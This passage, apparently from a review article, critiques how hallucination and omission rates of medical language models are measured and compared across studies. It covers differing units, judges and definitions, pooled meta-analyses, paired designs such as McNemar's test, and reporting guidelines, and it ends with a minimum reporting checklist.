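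Bodanki's and Shah's teams both studied tools that summarise real hospital records, and both used software to find the errors. Bodanki's rate of 11.79% is equivalent to about 7.1 flagged pieces of content per summary, about three times the 2.33 for ChatEHR.

Readers can't convert ChatEHR's rate per summary to a rate per claim without knowing how many claims a ChatEHR summary contains. If it contains 60, like Bodanki's summaries, ChatEHR's rate per claim is a third of the rate for Bodanki's tool. If it contains 20, the rates are equal, and if it contains fewer, ChatEHR's is higher. ChatEHR has the lower rate per summary, but not necessarily the lower rate per claim.

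The two rates also come from different judges, and no arithmetic can remove that difference. Based on its disagreements with physicians, Bodanki's detector could have reported 11.79% when the true rate was anywhere between about 9% and 15%. Nobody has published the equivalent range for ChatEHR's judge. To compare the rates, somebody would have to run one judge on both sets of summaries, or have the same clinicians check a sample of each.

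#### Difficult cases and trick questions

Yang and colleagues found hallucinations in 36.5% of responses, and Allaf and Ozcan found them in 89.8% of orthodontic responses. Both rates are percentages of responses, but Yang's raters looked for invented details about the patient, whereas 46% of the orthodontic responses (231 of 500) counted as hallucinated only because of a citation. If those 231 are not counted as hallucinated, the orthodontic rate falls to 43.6% (218 of 500), which is much closer to Yang's.

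Allaf and Ozcan put invented details into 45 of their questions, and the effect of these is harder to remove because the counts for the clinical tier give only wide limits. At least 60 of the 218 responses answered a question with an invented detail, so at most 158 came from the 275 responses to ordinary questions. The minimum is 5, so the rate for ordinary questions is between 2% and 57%, a range that includes Yang's 36.5%.

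Even an exact figure wouldn't make the studies comparable, because Yang's models had a case record to work from, while the orthodontic models answered from their training alone. To measure how much this difference affects the hallucination rate, researchers would have to test the same models with and without a case record.

### GPT-4's notes against doctors' notes

Asgari and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had lower error rates in their two best experiments, 8 and 11, than the doctors in Moramarco's study. But they compared only GPT-4's major errors with the doctors' errors of every severity.

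The table gives all the figures as errors per note. The last column gives the human figures as Asgari and colleagues cite them.

| Errors per note | Experiment 8 | Experiment 11 | All 450 notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 | not given |
| All hallucinations | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.42 | about 1 |
| Major omissions | 0.40 | 0 | 0.64 | not given |
| All omissions | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.8 | about 4 |

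The published comparison leaves out minor errors. On that count, experiment 8 seems to have a tenth as many omissions as the doctors, but with minor omissions included it has only about 16% fewer. Including minor hallucinations also reduces its advantage on hallucinations from 25-fold to threefold, which is still a clear difference.

Other differences also favour the model. Asgari and colleagues picked experiments 8 and 11, the best of 18, after seeing the results, whereas the human figure is an average. Across all 450 notes, the model averaged 3.8 omissions per note, almost the same as the doctors.

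The raters' procedures differed too. Moramarco's figure averages the counts of individual GPs, including their false alarms. In Asgari's study, a senior clinician settled disagreements before the errors were counted, which probably removed many false alarms.

The two studies also count omissions in slightly different units. Asgari's annotators marked omitted transcript sentences, while Moramarco's GPs listed missing facts. This difference could bias the comparison in either direction.

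Asgari and colleagues had a better comparison in their own study. For experiment 17, members of the company's clinical team wrote notes from consultation transcripts, and the researchers assessed those notes within the same framework. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so the comparison supports only half of the claim.

This result is also uncertain. The article's main text gives no counts for experiment 17 and doesn't name the GPT-4 experiment it was compared with, so the best prompts may still have beaten the clinicians on omissions. It doesn't mention whether the annotators knew if a clinician or GPT-4 wrote each note. Doctors also don't normally write notes from a transcript, and working from one makes it easier to include everything and harder to add what they saw for themselves.

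### What happened when reviewers tried to combine studies

*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* started from 2,051 records and ended with 21 sources, of which only five were empirical. The review gives no pooled rate, and its summary of the five studies makes the reason plain:

| Empirical study | What its main percentage measures |
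|---|---|
| Foundation models in medicine | Each model's score on the study's own test (97.9% for one, 61.9% for another) |
| Clinical pharmacy | Share of models that overlooked contraindications (75%) |
| Urology | Share of cases in which a system with document retrieval gave a better response than one without (88.5%) |
| Medical images | Improvement in factual accuracy (43.8%) |
| Support for learners | Reduction in hallucinations (70%) |

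An average of these numbers would be meaningless, even though all five studies met every criterion on the reviewers' quality checklist.

The definitions are also hard to combine. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* counts any misleading model-generated medical content as hallucination. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, lists "clinically consequential omission" as one of four types of hallucination, although most studies in the first table would not count such omissions.

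In some fields, reviewers have almost no hallucination rates to pool. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* covers 11 studies, only two of which quantified hallucination. In one, GPT-4 produced 3 invented scores on a short cognitive test and LLaMA-2 produced 27. The other found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from caregivers, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

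In *Navigating artificial intelligence (AI) accuracy*, Yoon, Lyu and colleagues meta-analysed how often LLMs hallucinate when answering oncology questions. A pooled incidence is useful only if the studies counted the same thing, so readers should check each study's definitions and units before quoting the figure.

#### What a pooled average can hide

Meta-analyses of accuracy have the same problem, and two of them report how large it is. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* pooled 19 studies and found an average accuracy of 76.2%, with an I² of 67.2%. The reviewers list differences in models and rating scales among the possible explanations. One study graded answers on a four-point scale for accuracy, while another used a score from 0 to 1 that also covered completeness.

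Exam results should be easier to combine, because each question has an agreed correct answer. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* pooled 39 studies and found that models answered 63.7% of questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from 60.3% to 67.1%, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall, runs from 29.7% to 91.7%. The I², the estimated share of variation in results due to differences between studies rather than chance, was 91.5%.

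Someone planning to use a model for dental questions would learn very little from the 63.7% figure. A pooled hallucination rate would probably be an even worse predictor of a new result, because the studies behind it would also differ in what counts as an error.

Wang and colleagues compared clinicians working with and without LLMs. They included ten studies, but each pooled outcome drew on only two or three, which is too few for most purposes. For diagnostic accuracy, two studies gave a ratio of 1.59 in favour of working with an LLM, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. The true effect could therefore be a large harm or a large benefit.

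Wang and colleagues give a factual error rate of about 26% to 36%, which is a range, not a pooled estimate. It describes work that clinicians and LLMs did together, so it isn't a model's own hallucination rate. Comparing it with Asgari's 1.47% would also require knowing what the errors are a percentage of. Wang and colleagues call for trials that share a core set of outcomes and prioritize safety and errors.

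### Designs that do allow comparison

The simplest solution is to test every system on the same items, with the same raters and rules. Yang and colleagues did this with seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 21.3% of responses (95% confidence interval 16.7% to 26.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 62.7% (56.7% to 68.3%). An unusual definition or a strict rater can't easily explain that gap, because the same definition and raters applied to both models. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because each model answered every case four times, but they would not overlap even if each case counted only once.

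The same design can isolate the effect of one change. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested models on medical images with and without clinical information about the patient. The models hallucinated in 1,026 of 1,260 assessments (81.4%) without the information and 849 of 1,260 (67.4%) with it. (The paper also gives the first rate as 83.5%, which doesn't match its count.) The overall rate of 74.4% is the average of the two conditions, so it would have been lower if more assessments had included the information.

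*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* applied the same kind of test to several commercial note-writing products, which all summarised the same consultation scenarios. A physician listened to the recordings and scored each summary out of 50 on ten attributes, such as accuracy and clinical usefulness. A separate score covered the severity of errors. Every product made mistakes, but some made many more than others. Easier patients can't explain the difference, because the consultations were the same.

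#### Matched statistics

When two systems answer the same items, the analysis should compare them item by item. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* examined plain-language documents for cancer patients. At least one critical error appeared in 5 of 25 documents written with a basic prompt and in 10 of 25 written with a prompt that also specified the style, although the second set scored better on automatic measures of text quality.

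If both sets of documents described the same 25 patients, McNemar's test would be suitable. It ignores the patients for whom both prompts succeeded or both failed, and asks whether the remaining ones favour one prompt more than chance would. The totals of 5 and 10 are compatible with different results:

| Patients with an error under both prompts | Under the basic prompt only | Under the style prompt only | p-value |
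|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.30 |

In the first case, the style prompt caused new errors and prevented none, which is fairly strong evidence given so few patients. In the second, it caused ten errors and prevented five. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two percentages, so a paper should publish the paired counts.

A paired test can also find no difference because the study is too small. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* put 61 questions to five chatbots. The paired analysis found no overall difference in safety, but every chatbot produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content, and the confidence intervals were wide. The paper warns that its results, collected over five days, don't establish a stable ranking or show that the chatbots are equally safe. It recommends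 generating each answer several times, querying the chatbots simultaneously or in random order, and using blinded evaluation where feasible.

#### A human baseline

Comparing a model with clinicians requires the same precautions. The clinician and the model should work from the same source, and raters should receive the notes in random order without knowing who wrote them. Moramarco and colleagues came close to this by hiding a doctor's note in each set.

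Comparisons between doctors' and models' notes also depend on what the notes were based on. If the doctor examined the patient but the model had only a transcript, the doctor's note may contain true observations that raters can't verify. If both worked from the transcript, the comparison is fairer, but readers learn less from it about notes from real consultations.

### What the reporting guidelines require

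Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, provide a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical studies of LLMs. Several of them bear on hallucination rates:

| Part of the rate | What authors should report under TRIPOD-LLM | What the checklist leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and reference | Presence and type of errors compared with a gold standard | What counts as a hallucination, and which gold standard suits the task |
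| Unit | A clear definition of the outcome and how they calculated it | Which unit to use, and whether to report the length of outputs |
| Omissions and severity | No specific item | Whether to count omissions or grade harm |
| Raters | Qualifications, instructions, number of annotators and agreement | Blinding, adjudication, and how many errors raters miss |
| Test set | Sources of the data and a description of them | Separate rates for each type of item |
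| Comparison | How they compared the model with other models, people or benchmarks | Whether all of them had the same items and raters |

Some of these items apply only to certain kinds of study. For example, the item on defining and calculating the outcome applies to studies that evaluate an existing model but not to those that mainly develop a new one.

*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a narrower checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence. It has 12 items and 39 subitems, which a panel of 48 settled after 531 people rated the candidate items. The panel stressed that authors must define their reference standard explicitly and describe how they evaluated performance. Authors should also identify the model, explain how they developed the prompts, and report the dates of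 their queries and the number of responses.

None of CHART's 12 items deals specifically with hallucination. Its glossary defines "ground truth" but not "hallucination", so authors can choose their own definition. A study of notes written from consultation transcripts would normally fall outside CHART's scope.

A paper could therefore follow either guideline and still report a rate that readers can't compare with other published rates. It might define hallucination clearly, describe its raters and report errors in 15% of responses, but omit that a typical response had 40 claims or that a third of the questions contained a false premise.

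Many studies report much less than this. In preparation for CHART, Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of chatbot health advice. Fewer than 40% reported key details of how the researchers queried the chatbot, such as the date or the number of prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, which applied TRIPOD-LLM to research on kidney disease, found that studies often left out details of the model's set-up and the prompts. Tam and colleagues found that few studies published the checklists they gave their human evaluators, although raters need every option defined.

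### The minimum a paper should report

To make a hallucination rate comparable, a paper should report at least the following:

- **Definition:** the exact rule, with examples of how it treats paraphrases, reasonable inferences and contradictions.
- **Reference:** what raters checked the output against, and whether they could see all of it.
- **Counts:** the numerator and denominator, the number of responses with at least one hallucination, and the average number of sentences or claims per response. Refusals and blank responses need their own count.
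- **Omissions:** a separate rate, divided by the number of facts or recommendations that the output should have contained.
- **Severity:** the number of errors in each class, and the rule for assigning them.
- **Raters:** their number and training, whether they knew who or what had written the text, their agreement before adjudication, and the rule for settling disputes. For an automated judge, the paper should give its sensitivity and specificity on natural outputs.
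- **Test set:** a separate rate for each type of item, especially those with a false premise.
- **Model:** the version, date, prompt and settings, and how many times it answered each case.
- **Comparisons:** paired counts for systems that answered the same items.

Researchers could cover much of this list by publishing one spreadsheet with a row for every checked statement and each rater's original label. Readers could then count by statement or by response, leave out minor errors, or exclude the trick questions. Privacy rules may prevent this for real patient records, but not for mock consultations or invented questions.
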